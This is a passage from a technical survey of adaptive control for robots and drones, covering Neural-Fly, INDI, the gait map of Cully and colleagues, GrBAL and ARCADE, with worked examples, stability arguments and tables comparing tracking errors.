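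Reversing a command means multiplying it by −1, and the weights a hypernetwork generates can multiply the policy's internal signals. Benad and colleagues prove that a standard network with the context as an ordinary input cannot exactly reproduce the product of the state and a continuously varying context. Such a network can switch between two fixed signs, but they argue that this makes it more sensitive to small errors in the context estimate. They train the hypernetwork only on the prediction task. When they also trained it on the policy's reward, scores fell almost to zero.

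The headline result is an 11.5 per cent gain over a policy that receives the true context as an additional input. This is a relative difference in average scores, not in success rates. On conditions outside the training range, the new method scored 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the comparison policy 0.61. The average also includes tasks with no reversal, such as walking under altered gravity. Benad and colleagues give these figures for the individual comparisons:

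| Compared with | Gain, all tasks | Gain, tasks needing incompatible commands |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 58.1% | 97.3% |
| True context as an input | 11.5% | 14.1% |
| True context through a hypernetwork | 4.6% | 5.8% |

The smaller gain in the last row suggests that much of the 11.5 per cent comes from using a hypernetwork, not from inferring the context. Training included both signs, so the reversal itself was within the training range. Only other properties, such as mass or arm length, took values beyond those in training.

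Tests with unfamiliar reversals are rarer. *Adaptation of Quadruped Robot Locomotion with Meta-Learning* (2021) reversed the commands to the middle joints of two legs at once, which had not happened in training. The real robot succeeded with three of the six pairs of legs and fell immediately with the others, although the simulated robot had failed with only one pair. Its policy had to recognize a new combination from a latent estimate, whereas RoboAda, a method for robot arms, fits its model to an unfamiliar body. Attri's *ActionShift* hides the order, sign, scale and other conventions of a simulated arm's commands. It finds that policies that succeed almost every time under known conventions succeed in less than 1 per cent of trials when the conventions are hidden.

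### The cost in ordinary conditions

Benad and colleagues' results show that a robust policy with no evidence about the context can perform slightly or much worse than an adaptive one, depending on the task. On new conditions within the training range, their domain-randomized policy scored 0.79 against 0.84 for their adaptive method in tasks where one behaviour suits all conditions fairly well, but 0.44 against 0.84 where the conditions required incompatible commands.

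Inferring the hidden conditions from recent motion avoids most of the loss in performance within the training range. In GRAM's simulations, training only against an adversary lowered the score in that range from 0.94 to 0.87, but GRAM scored 0.92. SPARC's lap times with familiar cars, including a penalty for unfinished laps, were between 0.5 and 1.2 per cent worse than those of the policy with no information about the car. Such a loss could decide a race, but it would matter much less for a robot carrying a load.

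Under ordinary conditions on the real Go2, the two policies trained for robustness were faster than the teacher-student policy, which had been the best of the three in simulation. Walking 6 metres took 7.95 seconds with GRAM, 8.07 with the adversarially trained policy and 8.62 with the teacher-student policy. Queeney and colleagues attribute the teacher-student policy's slowness to differences between the simulator and the real robot. A real robot on a flat floor is therefore already somewhat outside the training range, and a policy trained to tolerate unexpected conditions can be faster there as well as safer.

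GRAM's remaining drawback depends partly on the choice of δ. Raising δ would make the robot rely on its estimate more often in ordinary conditions, but it would also delay the switch to robust walking when conditions are new.

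## A drone in a wind tunnel: Neural-Fly

RMA, GRAM and SPARC estimate the hidden context with a network whose parameters stay fixed after training. If that network gives a wrong estimate in a new condition, nothing in the controller corrects it. In adaptive control, an older branch of engineering, the controller predicts a measurable quantity such as a force and adjusts its own parameters as the machine runs to reduce the prediction error.

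*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces adaptive control to 1950s autopilots for high-performance aircraft, which flew in too wide a range of conditions for one fixed set of gains to work. An influential update rule from 1958 could make the controlled system unstable, so engineers began to derive such rules from stability proofs instead.

Neural-Fly, a drone controller from the California Institute of Technology, combines such a rule with a pretrained network. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) trained the network on 12 minutes of flight in winds of up to 6.1 metres per second, then tested the drone in winds of up to 12.1 metres per second.

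### A force model with adjustable weights

Suppose a drone flies at speed v into a headwind of speed w, and its drag grows with the square of its speed through the air:

drag = c·(v + w)² = v²·c + v·2cw + 1·cw²

The controller has a measurement of v but not of w. In the expanded form, each term is a function of the drone's own speed (v², v or 1) multiplied by a number that depends on the wind (c, 2cw or cw²). Adaptive control typically uses a force model of this kind, a weighted sum of known functions:

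f(x, w) ≈ φ₁(x)·a₁ + φ₂(x)·a₂ + … = φ(x)·a

Here x is the drone's state, φ the list of functions, known as basis functions, and a the list of weights. The simplest update rule uses each new force measurement y to shift the weights against the prediction error:

change in a = −γ·(φ·a − y)·φ

where γ is a step size. For example, let c be 0.05 and the headwind 4 m/s, so that the correct weights are 0.05, 0.4 and 0.8. At 2 m/s the drone predicts a drag of 1.8 newtons. Now the wind rises to 6 m/s and the measured drag is 3.2 N. At this speed the three functions equal 4, 2 and 1, and a step size of 1/21 removes the whole error at once. The new weights are about 0.32, 0.53 and 0.87, and the controller can cancel the drag by pushing forward with an additional 3.2 N.

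### Weights that the flight path does not exercise

The correct weights for a 6 m/s wind are 0.05, 0.6 and 1.8, so the updated weights are wrong even though they give the right force. If the drone speeds up to 4 m/s, the model predicts 8.1 N when the true drag is 5.0 N. The old weights would have predicted 3.2 N, which is closer.

While the drone flies at a constant 2 m/s, infinitely many sets of weights fit the measurements equally well. It has to fly at three or more different speeds to determine three weights. The general condition is persistent excitation. In the definition that *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021) gives, there must be a window length T and a number α, both above zero, such that at every time t

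∫ φ(τ)·φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ α·I

where the integral runs from t to t + T and I is the identity matrix. In other words, every window of length T must exercise every combination of weights by at least a fixed amount. At constant speed, the left side is zero for two of the three independent combinations, so the condition fails. When it holds, standard update rules bring the weights to their true values, provided that the model's form is right and noise is absent.

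A drone could meet the condition by weaving or changing speed, but then it would no longer follow its path closely. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this conflict to Feldbaum's 1960 work on "dual control", in which a command should both probe the system and keep it safe. Poor excitation can also lead to what control engineers call bursting. Noise can push unexercised weights far from their true values without visibly affecting the prediction. When the path later changes, these weights produce the wrong forces, and the machine may oscillate until the oscillation supplies the missing information.

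### Estimating the force without basis functions

Some controllers, such as incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI), avoid the problem by estimating only the total unknown force, which they can do from accelerometer readings at any speed. Suppose the lifting axis with the unseen half kilogram had an accelerometer. The controller commands 9.8 N and measures an acceleration of −3.3 m/s² when it should be zero. It multiplies the difference by the nominal mass of 1 kg and adds 3.3 N to its command. This supplies only two thirds of the missing 4.9 N, because the carriage is heavier than the controller assumes. Each further correction removes two thirds of what remains, so the shortfall is below 0.2 N after three corrections.

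Tal and Karaman (2018), in *Accurate Tracking of Aggressive Quadrotor Trajectories*, used INDI on a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The drone flew at up to 12.9 m/s with a root-mean-square position error of 6.6 cm, without any model of air resistance. They also attached a drag plate to the drone, and pulled on the drone with a rope while it hovered. An increment is only useful if the controller has an accurate value for the current thrust, so they measured each motor's speed with optical sensors.

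L1 adaptive control predicts the drone's velocity during flight and attributes any difference from the actual velocity to an unknown force. It smooths its estimate of that force with a filter, then uses the smoothed estimate to cancel the force.

In both methods, more smoothing keeps more sensor noise out of the commands but delays the estimate more. The delay matters on a curved path, where the drone's speed through the air changes constantly even in a steady wind. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) notes that such methods typically work only against slow, nearly constant disturbances. A model with the right basis functions has less of this delay because its predicted drag changes with v, while the weights can stay the same.

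### Learning the functions from flight data

The basis functions for a real drone in wind are harder to write down than those for the drag formula, because the air flows through four propellers and around a tilting body. O'Connell and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to produce them. The network takes 11 inputs, which give the drone's velocity, its orientation and the commands to its four motors, and outputs four numbers. Each of the three components of the wind force is a weighted sum of these four numbers, so there are 12 weights.

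The Neural-Fly paper proves that a smooth force can be separated into φ(x) and a(w) as accurately as desired, given enough functions. For the drag formula, three are enough. The proof does not show that four are enough for the real drone, so the evidence for that choice comes from the flight tests.

The drone weighed about 2.6 kg, was 85 cm wide, and carried an ordinary open-source flight controller and a Raspberry Pi computer. It flew random paths in front of a wall of 1,296 small fans, for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from still air to 6.1 m/s. Sampling 50 times a second produced 36,000 data points. For each point, O'Connell and colleagues calculated the acceleration from the recorded motion and subtracted the effects of gravity and thrust. The network was trained to predict the force that remained.

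Each round of training uses data from one wind. A least-squares fit on 128 samples finds the best weights a for the current functions. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the prediction error on 256 other samples, taking into account how the fitted weights would change as the network changes. The network therefore learns functions that predict accurately once the weights have been fitted to a small amount of data, which is how the drone will use them. This is called meta-learning. Training took five minutes on a desktop computer.

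### Keeping the wind out of the functions

A drone has to lean into the wind to hold its course, so its tilt partly indicates the wind speed. During training, the network could learn to identify each wind from the drone's typical tilt and output the force that usually goes with it. The weights could then stay the same in every wind. This would fit the recordings, but a drone also tilts when it brakes or accelerates. If it braked in a light wind at the angle typical of a strong one, the model would predict the strong wind's force. The dashboard light in de Haan and colleagues' driving example causes the same kind of error.

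To discourage this, O'Connell and colleagues train a second network, h, to guess from the output of φ which of the six winds a sample came from. The two networks have opposing goals:

max over h, min over φ and a: Σ [ ‖y − φ(x)·a‖² − α·loss(h(φ(x)), k) ]

Here k is the true wind, and the loss is large when h predicts it poorly. Training adjusts h to reduce this loss, and φ to increase it while still predicting the force y. If the wind can't be identified from φ's output, the weights a have to account for the differences between winds, and the controller can update these weights in flight.

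The balance depends on α, which is set to 0.1. Tilt also affects the force directly, so a large α could remove information that the force prediction needs. After about 300 passes through the data, a network trained without h began to make larger errors than the full version on figure-eight flights left out of training. The fitted weights also clustered more clearly by wind speed when the network was trained with h. The flight comparisons did not include a network trained without h, so they do not show how much training with h improves the flying.

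### An update from two errors

In flight, the network stays fixed and only the 12 weights change. The controller commands the force that the nominal model requires, adds a spring-and-damper correction, and subtracts the predicted wind force φ·a. It updates the weights according to

da/dt = −λ·a − P·φᵀ·R⁻¹·(φ·a − y) + P·φᵀ·s

The first term pulls the weights slowly towards zero. The second reduces the error in the predicted force, as in the simple rule above, where R represents the noise in the measured force y. The third depends on the tracking error s, which combines the velocity and position errors. If the drone keeps ending up downwind of its path, the model must be underestimating the wind force, and this term raises the estimate.

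P is a matrix that sets how quickly each weight changes. It has an update rule of its own:

dP/dt = −2λ·P + Q − P·φᵀ·R⁻¹·φ·P

P grows at a rate set by Q and shrinks for combinations of weights that the flight is providing data about. When the flight has provided no data about a combination for a while, P is large for that combination, which can then change quickly once new data arrive. Without the tracking term, the two rules amount to a Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating changing quantities from noisy measurements.

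A good estimator and a good controller can still be unstable together, because each affects the data of the other. The tracking term prevents this, as a one-dimensional case shows. Let m be the mass, K a damping gain and e the error in a single weight. In a steady wind that the functions fit exactly,

m·ds/dt = −K·s − φ·e

With P constant and only the tracking term active, the weight error changes at the rate P·φ·s. Now take the quantity V = m·s²/2 + e²/(2P), which is zero only if both errors are zero. Its rate of change is

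s·(−K·s − φ·e) + e·φ·s = −K·s²

The two terms with φ·e cancel, so V can never grow. The force-prediction term adds a further −φ²·e²/R, which reduces the weight error whenever φ is not zero.

### What the stability theorem guarantees

The complete proof extends this argument to changing winds, noisy measurements and imperfect functions. The position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than the greatest value over time of

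C₁·‖d‖ + C₂·‖ε‖ + C₃·(λ·‖a‖ + ‖da/dt‖)

Here d is the part of the wind force that no choice of weights can reproduce, ε is the measurement noise, and a is the ideal set of weights for the present wind. The last term is larger when the wind changes quickly. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants that depend on the functions, the drone and the gains.

The theorem does not require persistent excitation. The term −λ·a makes weights that the path does not exercise decay towards zero instead of drifting without limit. The drone still does not learn these weights, and a change of path can cause a temporary error, but that error is bounded. The same term also pulls correct weights away from their values, which is why λ·‖a‖ appears in the formula.

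The proof holds for any bounded d, including in winds stronger than those in training. It does not limit how large d may become in those winds, so the error cannot grow without bound but may still be large. The proof also assumes that the drone produces the commanded force at once. The real drone first has to tilt, which a separate controller without a learned model handled, and computation and communication added delays of 15 to 30 milliseconds. The motors also have a maximum thrust, and O'Connell and colleagues leave behaviour near that limit to future work.

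### Figure-eights in winds beyond the training range

In the main test, the drone flew an upright figure-eight, 2.5 m wide and 1.5 m tall, once every 6.28 seconds. O'Connell and colleagues measured the drone's average distance from its intended position over six laps, in centimetres.

| Controller | Still air | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Gusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear baseline | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
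| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly, constant functions | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, functions from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

The nonlinear baseline corrects for wind only through an integral term, like the one described for the lifting axis. This term removed the wind's average push within a lap but could not follow changes during the lap.

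Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every wind, but its lead over INDI fell from 54 per cent in still air to 14 per cent at 12.1 m/s. The theorem suggests that the lead shrank because the learned functions fit less well at that speed, which is twice the highest in training and produces roughly four times the drag on a hovering drone. INDI does not learn from training data, so it does not have this problem. It might overtake Neural-Fly in stronger wind, but the tunnel could not produce any.

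The version with constant functions uses the same update law but estimates only the total force, much as INDI and L1 do. Replacing the constant functions with learned ones cut the error by 22 per cent at 12.1 m/s and by 43 per cent in gusts. Most of Neural-Fly's advantage in gusts therefore comes from the learned functions rather than the update law.

The gusting wind followed the formula 8.5 + 2.4·sin(t) m/s, so it varied between 6.1 and 10.9 m/s and never dropped below the fastest training wind. The training winds had all been steady. But the gusts repeated every 6.28 seconds, exactly the time of one lap, so each one reached the drone at the same point on the figure-eight. Real gusts would reach it at varying points and often rise more abruptly.

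The comparison with INDI also depends on the hardware. Tal and Karaman's drone weighed about 0.6 kg and had motor-speed sensors and a much faster control loop. O'Connell and colleagues ran every controller at 50 updates a second on a larger drone without motor-speed sensors. Their results show which method works best on ordinary equipment, but not how well INDI can perform on a drone built for it.

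### Another drone, narrow gates and open air

To learn the functions from another drone, O'Connell and colleagues repeated the training flights with an Intel Aero, which is 52 cm wide, weighs a little over half as much as their drone, and has motors that are not tilted. Using the Aero's functions on their larger drone increased the average error by only 0.5 to 1.1 cm. The functions seem to describe how air acts on quadrotors of this general layout, while the weights adjust for differences in size and wind.

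They also flew the larger drone through gates 110 cm wide, leaving about 10 cm of clearance at the closest point. It passed through safely in a steady wind of 3.1 m/s and in a wind that varied around that speed, again in time with the laps.

Outdoors, the drone used satellite positioning instead of the tunnel's motion-capture cameras. In winds of up to 4.9 m/s, it flew the figure-eight with an average error of 7.5 cm, about twice the indoor error at 4.2 m/s. Without the cameras, this error was presumably measured against the drone's own position estimate, and if so, it leaves out any mistake in that estimate. No other controller was tested outdoors for comparison, and the wind stayed within the training range.

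### Disturbances that do not fit the model

Neural-Fly's model assumes that the disturbance is a function of the drone's own state, with weights that change slowly. In *Unified Meta-Representation and Feedback Calibration for General Disturbance Estimation*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out that a swinging load or a sudden push fits this assumption poorly. They give the basis functions a short history of states as input and train them in simulation on randomly generated disturbances instead of on flights in selected winds. They also add a feedback correction that reduces whatever error the learned model leaves, as INDI would.

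In a simulated flight with an unknown mass and air resistance, L1 adaptive control had a position error of 16.7 cm. Their model had an error of 15.8 cm with an update law like Neural-Fly's and 8.3 cm with the feedback correction added. A more accurate force estimate does not always improve flight. On a real quadrotor with a 100-gram hanging load and a foam shell, the most accurate estimate made the drone oscillate because the estimate changed faster than the drone could tilt.

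Another solution is to let a conventional controller handle the wind. In *GustPilot* (2026), a learned policy sets only the desired velocity of a 50-gram Crazyflie drone, and a lower-level INDI controller corrects for winds of up to 7 m/s.

### Adapting the functions as well as the weights

Neural-Fly cannot change its basis functions in flight. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation* (Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas, 2026) uses 25 cosine functions of the drone's state, with randomly drawn frequencies, and adapts one further number, the bandwidth, which sets how sharply all the cosines vary with the state. A larger bandwidth suits a force that changes more abruptly with speed.

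Neural-Fly subtracts the predicted force from its command, whereas Zhou and colleagues feed the 75 weights and the bandwidth into a learned policy. The policy trains in simulation for 50 seconds on one graphics card, with weights and bandwidth drawn at random. These inputs have the same role as the latent estimate in RMA, but the drone computes them in flight by repeatedly reducing its force-prediction error rather than with a fixed network.

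In the tests, a Crazyflie drone flew close above a box for part of its path, in a wind of 1.5 to 2.5 m/s, or with a hanging load of 20 per cent of its mass. Near a surface, the air beneath the propellers pushes the drone upwards (ground effect). The table gives root-mean-square position errors in centimetres.

| Controller | Ground effect | Wind | Hanging load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy with L1 force estimate | 7.12 | 9.95 | 7.37 |
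| Learned policy with RMA-style force estimate | 8.64 | 9.39 | 7.20 |
| Kernel method | 6.41 | 8.80 | 6.68 |
| Kernel method, bandwidth fixed | 6.92 | 9.76 | 6.95 |
| Kernel method, nothing updated | 14.41 | 10.78 | 15.20 |

Updating the weights more than halved the error for ground effect and the hanging load. Adapting the bandwidth as well reduced it by a further 4 to 10 per cent. In wind, the complete method was only 18 per cent better than no adaptation, perhaps because the wind was weak. The two policies with other estimators were trained with a different procedure, so their larger errors are not due to the estimators alone. Zhou and colleagues did not test Neural-Fly.

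The method has no stability proof, and its 75 weights make persistent excitation harder to achieve than Neural-Fly's 12 do. Zhou and colleagues did not observe bursting but warn that it could occur during rapid changes. They suggest that the drone could choose its motion partly to gather information, though this probing would again conflict with accurate flight.

### Adjusting one per cent of a network

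In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control*, Altawaitan and Atanasov (2026) adapt a network that predicts the drone's complete motion, instead of a separate force to add to a known model. They trained it entirely on a simulated 1 kg quadrotor. A predictive controller uses the network to simulate the next half second and chooses the motor thrusts that should keep the drone closest to its path.

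Updating all of the network's roughly 10,000 parameters in flight would take too long. They therefore use low-rank adaptation, which restricts the changes to a few directions. For each weight matrix W, they find the five directions in which it has the greatest effect, and replace W with

W + U·Σ·M·Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V describe those five directions and stay fixed. Only M, a 5 × 5 matrix that starts at zero, changes in flight. With four weight matrices, this leaves 100 adjustable numbers.

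They then attached a 350-gram load to the real drone, 35 per cent of its mass. Adaptation reduced the position error by 21 per cent on a figure-eight, from 13.6 to 10.7 cm, and by 26 per cent on a circle, from 13.4 to 9.9 cm. With adaptation, the drone climbed to its intended height of 1 m within about seven seconds, but without it the drone stayed too low, much like the lifting axis with its unseen half kilogram.

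The experiment compared the adapting model only with the same model left unchanged. An integral term or a single adaptive weight can also correct for a constant extra load, so the test does not show that the drone needed a neural model to handle it. Seven seconds may be acceptable for a load attached before the flight, but it would be slow for a drone that drops its load in mid-air.

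## Sudden changes: a lost leg and a dropped load

When a drone releases its load in flight, its controller has to stop compensating for the weight almost at once. As with the smoothing in INDI and L1 control, a longer memory makes the controller's estimate of the load steadier but slower to change, because measurements from before the release stay in the average.

Suppose a 550-gram drone estimates its load 30 times a second. Each measurement has a typical error of 50 grams, and the estimate moves a fixed fraction k of the way towards it:

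new estimate = (1 − k)·old estimate + k·measurement

While the load stays the same, the typical error of the estimate is 50·√(k/(2 − k)) grams. If the drone drops a load of 175 grams, the estimate after n more updates is still 175·(1 − k)ⁿ grams, apart from noise.

| k | Typical error, constant load | Estimate one second after release | Time to fall below 17.5 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 g | 95 g | 3.8 s |
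| 0.5 | 29 g | 0 g | 0.13 s |

With k = 0.02, the controller is still compensating after one second for 95 grams that the drone no longer carries, and the surplus thrust would accelerate the drone upwards at 1.7 m/s². With k = 0.5, it recovers almost immediately, but its thrust jitters with the noise for the rest of the flight. No fixed k avoids both problems, and Neural-Fly's settings λ and Q involve a similar compromise.

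### A map of gaits to search after an injury

One way to avoid outdated evidence is to start again from knowledge gained beforehand in simulation. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) did this with a six-legged robot that has 18 motors and measures its own walking speed with a depth camera. Its gait is a repeating pattern set by 36 numbers. Searching for a good combination after an injury would take far too long, so they did most of the search in advance, on a simulation of the undamaged robot.

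The researchers sorted gaits by the share of time that each leg spends on the ground, using five levels from 0 to 100 per cent. For six legs, this gives 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. The search program repeatedly picked a stored gait, changed some of its numbers at random, simulated the result and kept it if it was faster than the gait already in its cell. After 40 million simulations, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, the map contained about 13,000 gaits. Many of them are slower than the best gait when the robot is undamaged, but one that barely uses the middle left leg becomes useful if the robot loses that leg.

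The injured robot tries a promising gait for five seconds and compares its speed with the map's prediction. A statistical model then corrects the predictions for that gait and similar ones. If the map predicts 0.32 m/s and the robot manages only 0.05 m/s, the settings that Cully and colleagues used lower the prediction by about 0.20 m/s for a gait in which one leg spends 25 percentage points more time on the ground. If that leg spends 100 points more time on the ground, the prediction falls by only 0.02 m/s. A single failed trial can therefore rule out many similar gaits. The search stops when a tested gait reaches 90 per cent of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

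The table gives median speeds in metres per second over 40 runs per condition, next to a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

When the robot was damaged, the search typically took about a minute and eight trials. The standard gait is a weak baseline because it doesn't adapt to damage. A comparison in simulation is more informative. The same kind of statistical search, run directly over the 36 numbers without the map, did not find a working gait.

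The method works without a diagnosis of the damage. The user decides how large a drop in performance starts a search, and each search begins from the original map. But the robot can only find behaviours that are in the map. In a second experiment, a robot arm with eight joints had to drop a ball into a bin after 14 kinds of joint damage. It succeeded in all 15 runs for each of 12 kinds, but in only 60 and 80 per cent of runs for the other two, where the postures it needed were missing from the map. The robot must also survive its failed trials. A six-legged robot can stand still between trials, but a drone with a bad controller may crash during the first trial.

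### Adapting a model with one gradient step

GrBAL, short for gradient-based adaptive learner, does without separate trials. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to predict the robot's next state from its current state and command. At every step, the robot adjusts the network's parameters θ once, using its prediction errors over the last M steps:

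θ′ = θ − α·∇L(last M steps; θ)

Here L is the prediction error and α is the step size. GrBAL uses meta-learning, as Neural-Fly does, but adjusts the whole network instead of only a final set of weights. Training sets θ so that the adjusted parameters θ′ predict the next K steps well.

A planner uses the adjusted network to simulate many random sequences of commands, and sends the robot the first command of the best sequence. The robot then discards θ′ and starts again from θ at the next step. In the simulated tests M was 16 or 32, so measurements more than 32 steps old had no influence. Fitting a model to so few measurements would normally make it very noisy. Meta-training counteracts this because θ already contains what the different conditions have in common, so the recent data only have to supply what is specific to the current one.

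The real robot was a small six-legged machine with two motors, each driving the three legs on one side. Nagabandi and colleagues recorded about 30 minutes of random motion on each of three surfaces: carpet, styrofoam and artificial turf. None of these recordings included a missing leg, a slope or a payload.

They then removed a front leg, or gave the robot a weight to pull. In both tests GrBAL followed the intended path better than the same kind of model without adaptation. It also beat a model that adapted in the same way but had not been meta-trained, which suggests that adaptation alone was not enough. *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-Environments through Meta-RL*, the project's web page, calls the lost leg "particularly catastrophic" for the unadapted model and says GrBAL coped by using a peculiar swivelling gait. The payload tests covered a straight path and a right turn. These results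 appear only as plots, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

On the three training surfaces, adaptation made no clear difference. Across 12 combinations of surface and path, GrBAL had the lower error in five, the unadapted model had the lower error in six, and the two tied in one.

In *Robots that learn to adapt*, Nagabandi and Clavera (2019) write that GrBAL adapts in a few steps, or milliseconds, while the gait map requires several trials. The real robot received ten commands a second, so a few steps are several tenths of a second, which is still far less than a minute. They also acknowledge that, because GrBAL always restarts from θ, a robot that loses the same leg for the hundredth time does no better than it did the first time.

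### Estimating whether conditions have just changed

GrBAL uses only recent data, even when nothing has changed for minutes. Changepoint detection lets a controller use a long history while conditions are steady and shorten it only when the data show signs of a sudden change. *ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a drone that drops a load.

Their model has the same two parts as Neural-Fly's, functions learned beforehand and weights that change in flight:

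next state = f(x, u) + θ·z(x, u) + noise

Here f is the nominal model, z is a list of eight numbers that a neural network computes from the state x and command u, and θ contains the weights on those numbers. The training data came from nine minutes of flight with loads of 10, 100 or 200 grams fixed rigidly to the drone. A penalty during training spreads the eight numbers out, so that each weight is easier to estimate separately using flight data.

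The drone updates θ by Bayesian linear regression. This method keeps a best estimate of the weights and a matrix Σ that describes how uncertain they are. With σ² as the noise variance, each observation changes Σ as follows:

Σ_new⁻¹ = γ·Σ_old⁻¹ + z·zᵀ/σ²

The inverse of Σ measures the evidence collected so far. With γ = 1, all past evidence continues to count fully, so each new observation shifts the weights less. After a change, γ drops below 1, so earlier evidence counts for less and the next observations can shift the weights further.

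Whether a change has occurred depends on the latest prediction error. If nothing has changed, the error should be small. If conditions have just changed, the old weights are less reliable and a larger error is plausible. Let L₀ and L₁ be the probability densities of the observed error in these two cases, and π the probability of a change at any step before looking at the data. Bayes' rule then gives

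P(change) = π·L₁ / (π·L₁ + (1 − π)·L₀)

The drone used π = 0.05. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 1 cm without a change and 3 cm just after one. The probability of a change is then 3 per cent for an error of 1 cm, 49 per cent for 3 cm and 96 per cent for 4 cm.

One large error could also come from a stray measurement, so ARCADE keeps a list of possible histories, each with its own weights. At every step, each history splits into one with a change and one without, and ARCADE keeps the 15 most probable. The final prediction is a weighted average of the predictions from these histories. Yadav and colleagues relate this to Bayesian online changepoint detection, an earlier method that tracks the probability of each possible time since the last change.

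The paper also proves a limit on how much the total squared prediction error can exceed that of the best model chosen in hindsight, which has a separate set of weights for each period between changes. This limit grows in proportion to the number of changes but only logarithmically with time. The proof appears to require that the correct history stays on the list, which keeping only 15 histories cannot guarantee.

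The drone's planner simulates the next second of flight and weighs deviation from the planned motion against control effort. When the model is uncertain, ARCADE multiplies the penalty for deviation by

1 + 10·ln(1 + 1000·s²)

where s² is the variance of the prediction. It combines the uncertainty of the weights, the disagreement between histories and the noise in z. A variance of 0.001 makes the penalty about eight times larger. This is meant to keep the drone away from states where its model is unreliable. It is caution in the sense of staying close to the path, and it may call for stronger commands rather than gentler ones.

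### Releasing a swinging load in flight

In the main test, a drone of about 550 grams flew a figure-eight with a load swinging from a cable, and an electromagnet released the load partway through. Training had included neither swinging nor release, since the loads were rigidly attached. Yadav and colleagues made ten flights for each combination of load and speed. The table gives root-mean-square position errors in centimetres for three of the nine combinations.

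| Controller | 75 g, 0.5 m/s | 175 g, 0.5 m/s | 175 g, 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 8.6 | 13.8 | 26.9 |
| L1 adaptive control | 8.1 | 11.8 | 21.8 |
| Neural network, last layer adapted by gradient steps | 7.7 | 10.1 | 17.8 |
| ARCADE without changepoint detection | 6.5 | 8.0 | 13.5 |
| ARCADE | 5.4 | 7.1 | 12.0 |

The height error jumped at the release under every controller because the thrust suddenly exceeded the weight. In the plotted results, ARCADE returned to within 5 cm of the right height sooner than every other controller, including the version without detection.

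It is less clear whether the improvement came from detecting the release. In these flights, γ at a detected change was 0.994, so each detection reduced the weight of earlier evidence by only 0.6 per cent. At 30 updates a second, old evidence would still have half its weight after nearly four seconds, even if a change were detected at every step. Such a small reduction also makes L₀ and L₁ almost equal, so by the formula above, one reading would have to be more than 31 standard deviations off to raise the probability of a change from 5 to 50 per cent.

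The version without detection never discards evidence, which is a handicap when the load swings as well as when it is dropped. Detection reduced the error by 17 per cent with the lightest load at the lowest speed, but by only 11 per cent with the heaviest load at the highest speed, even though releasing a heavy load causes a bigger jump. Steadily forgetting a little of the old evidence might have worked just as well, but the flights did not include a version of ARCADE that did this.

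The effect was larger in a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, where γ was 0.81. Yadav and colleagues pushed the cart and reduced the masses by 10 per cent at known times. In the run they plotted, the detected changes closely matched those times. Over ten runs, detection cut the prediction error from 10.3 to 5.8.

### A heavier torso, detected but not corrected

ARCADE's planner can turn a corrected model into new commands, but an alarm alone does not correct the model. Zhao (2026) found this in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, using a simulated two-legged walker whose controller plans from camera images. The walker's average score fell to about 26 points when its torso had three or five times its normal mass. It scored 975 when the only change was doubled joint damping.

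The change was easy to detect. A frozen image network condensed recent frames into a list of numbers, and the alarm score was the list's distance from its normal range. A stretch of motion with a changed mass scored higher than a normal one at least 99 per cent of the time. With the threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms, the detector caught more than 95 per cent of the abnormal stretches for every mass tested, including masses not used to set it up.

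On the lifting axis, such an alarm nearly solves the problem, because there is one motor and the carriage can only be too high or too low. A walker has several joints, and a heavy torso may require more torque at the hip while the leg carries weight but not while it swings forward. The alarm score is a single number, so it doesn't indicate which joint to correct, in which direction, or when in the stride.

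Zhao tried several remedies. Penalizing plans that lead to unfamiliar states did not help, because it gave the planner no better plan to choose. Retraining the whole controller on the heavy torso lowered performance under normal conditions by 20 to 50 points, and using a single correction network for all conditions lowered it by 410.

Local expert growth, the method that worked best, leaves the original controller unchanged. The image network classifies the current motion as normal, triple mass or fivefold mass. Each abnormal class has its own expert, a small network that adds a correction to the controller's command. To train an expert, Zhao compared actions from high-scoring and low-scoring stretches of motion with the heavy torso, and moved the corrected command towards the high-scoring actions.

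Over two sets of 30 runs, the experts added 5 to 7 points with triple mass and 6 to 8 points with fivefold mass, and did not significantly change the normal score. These gains are unlikely to be due to chance, but they raise the score only from about 26 to 33, so the walker still mostly fails. The results are therefore better evidence for the claim in the paper's title than for the remedy.

Another test reduced the motors' gear ratio to 0.3 of its normal value. The expert for this condition picked the better of two recorded actions 78 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the torso experts, yet it lowered the average score by 17 points. Zhao attributes the drop to the original controller's scores with weak gearing, which varied so widely, from about 15 to 90 points, that the comparisons between actions mostly reflected luck.

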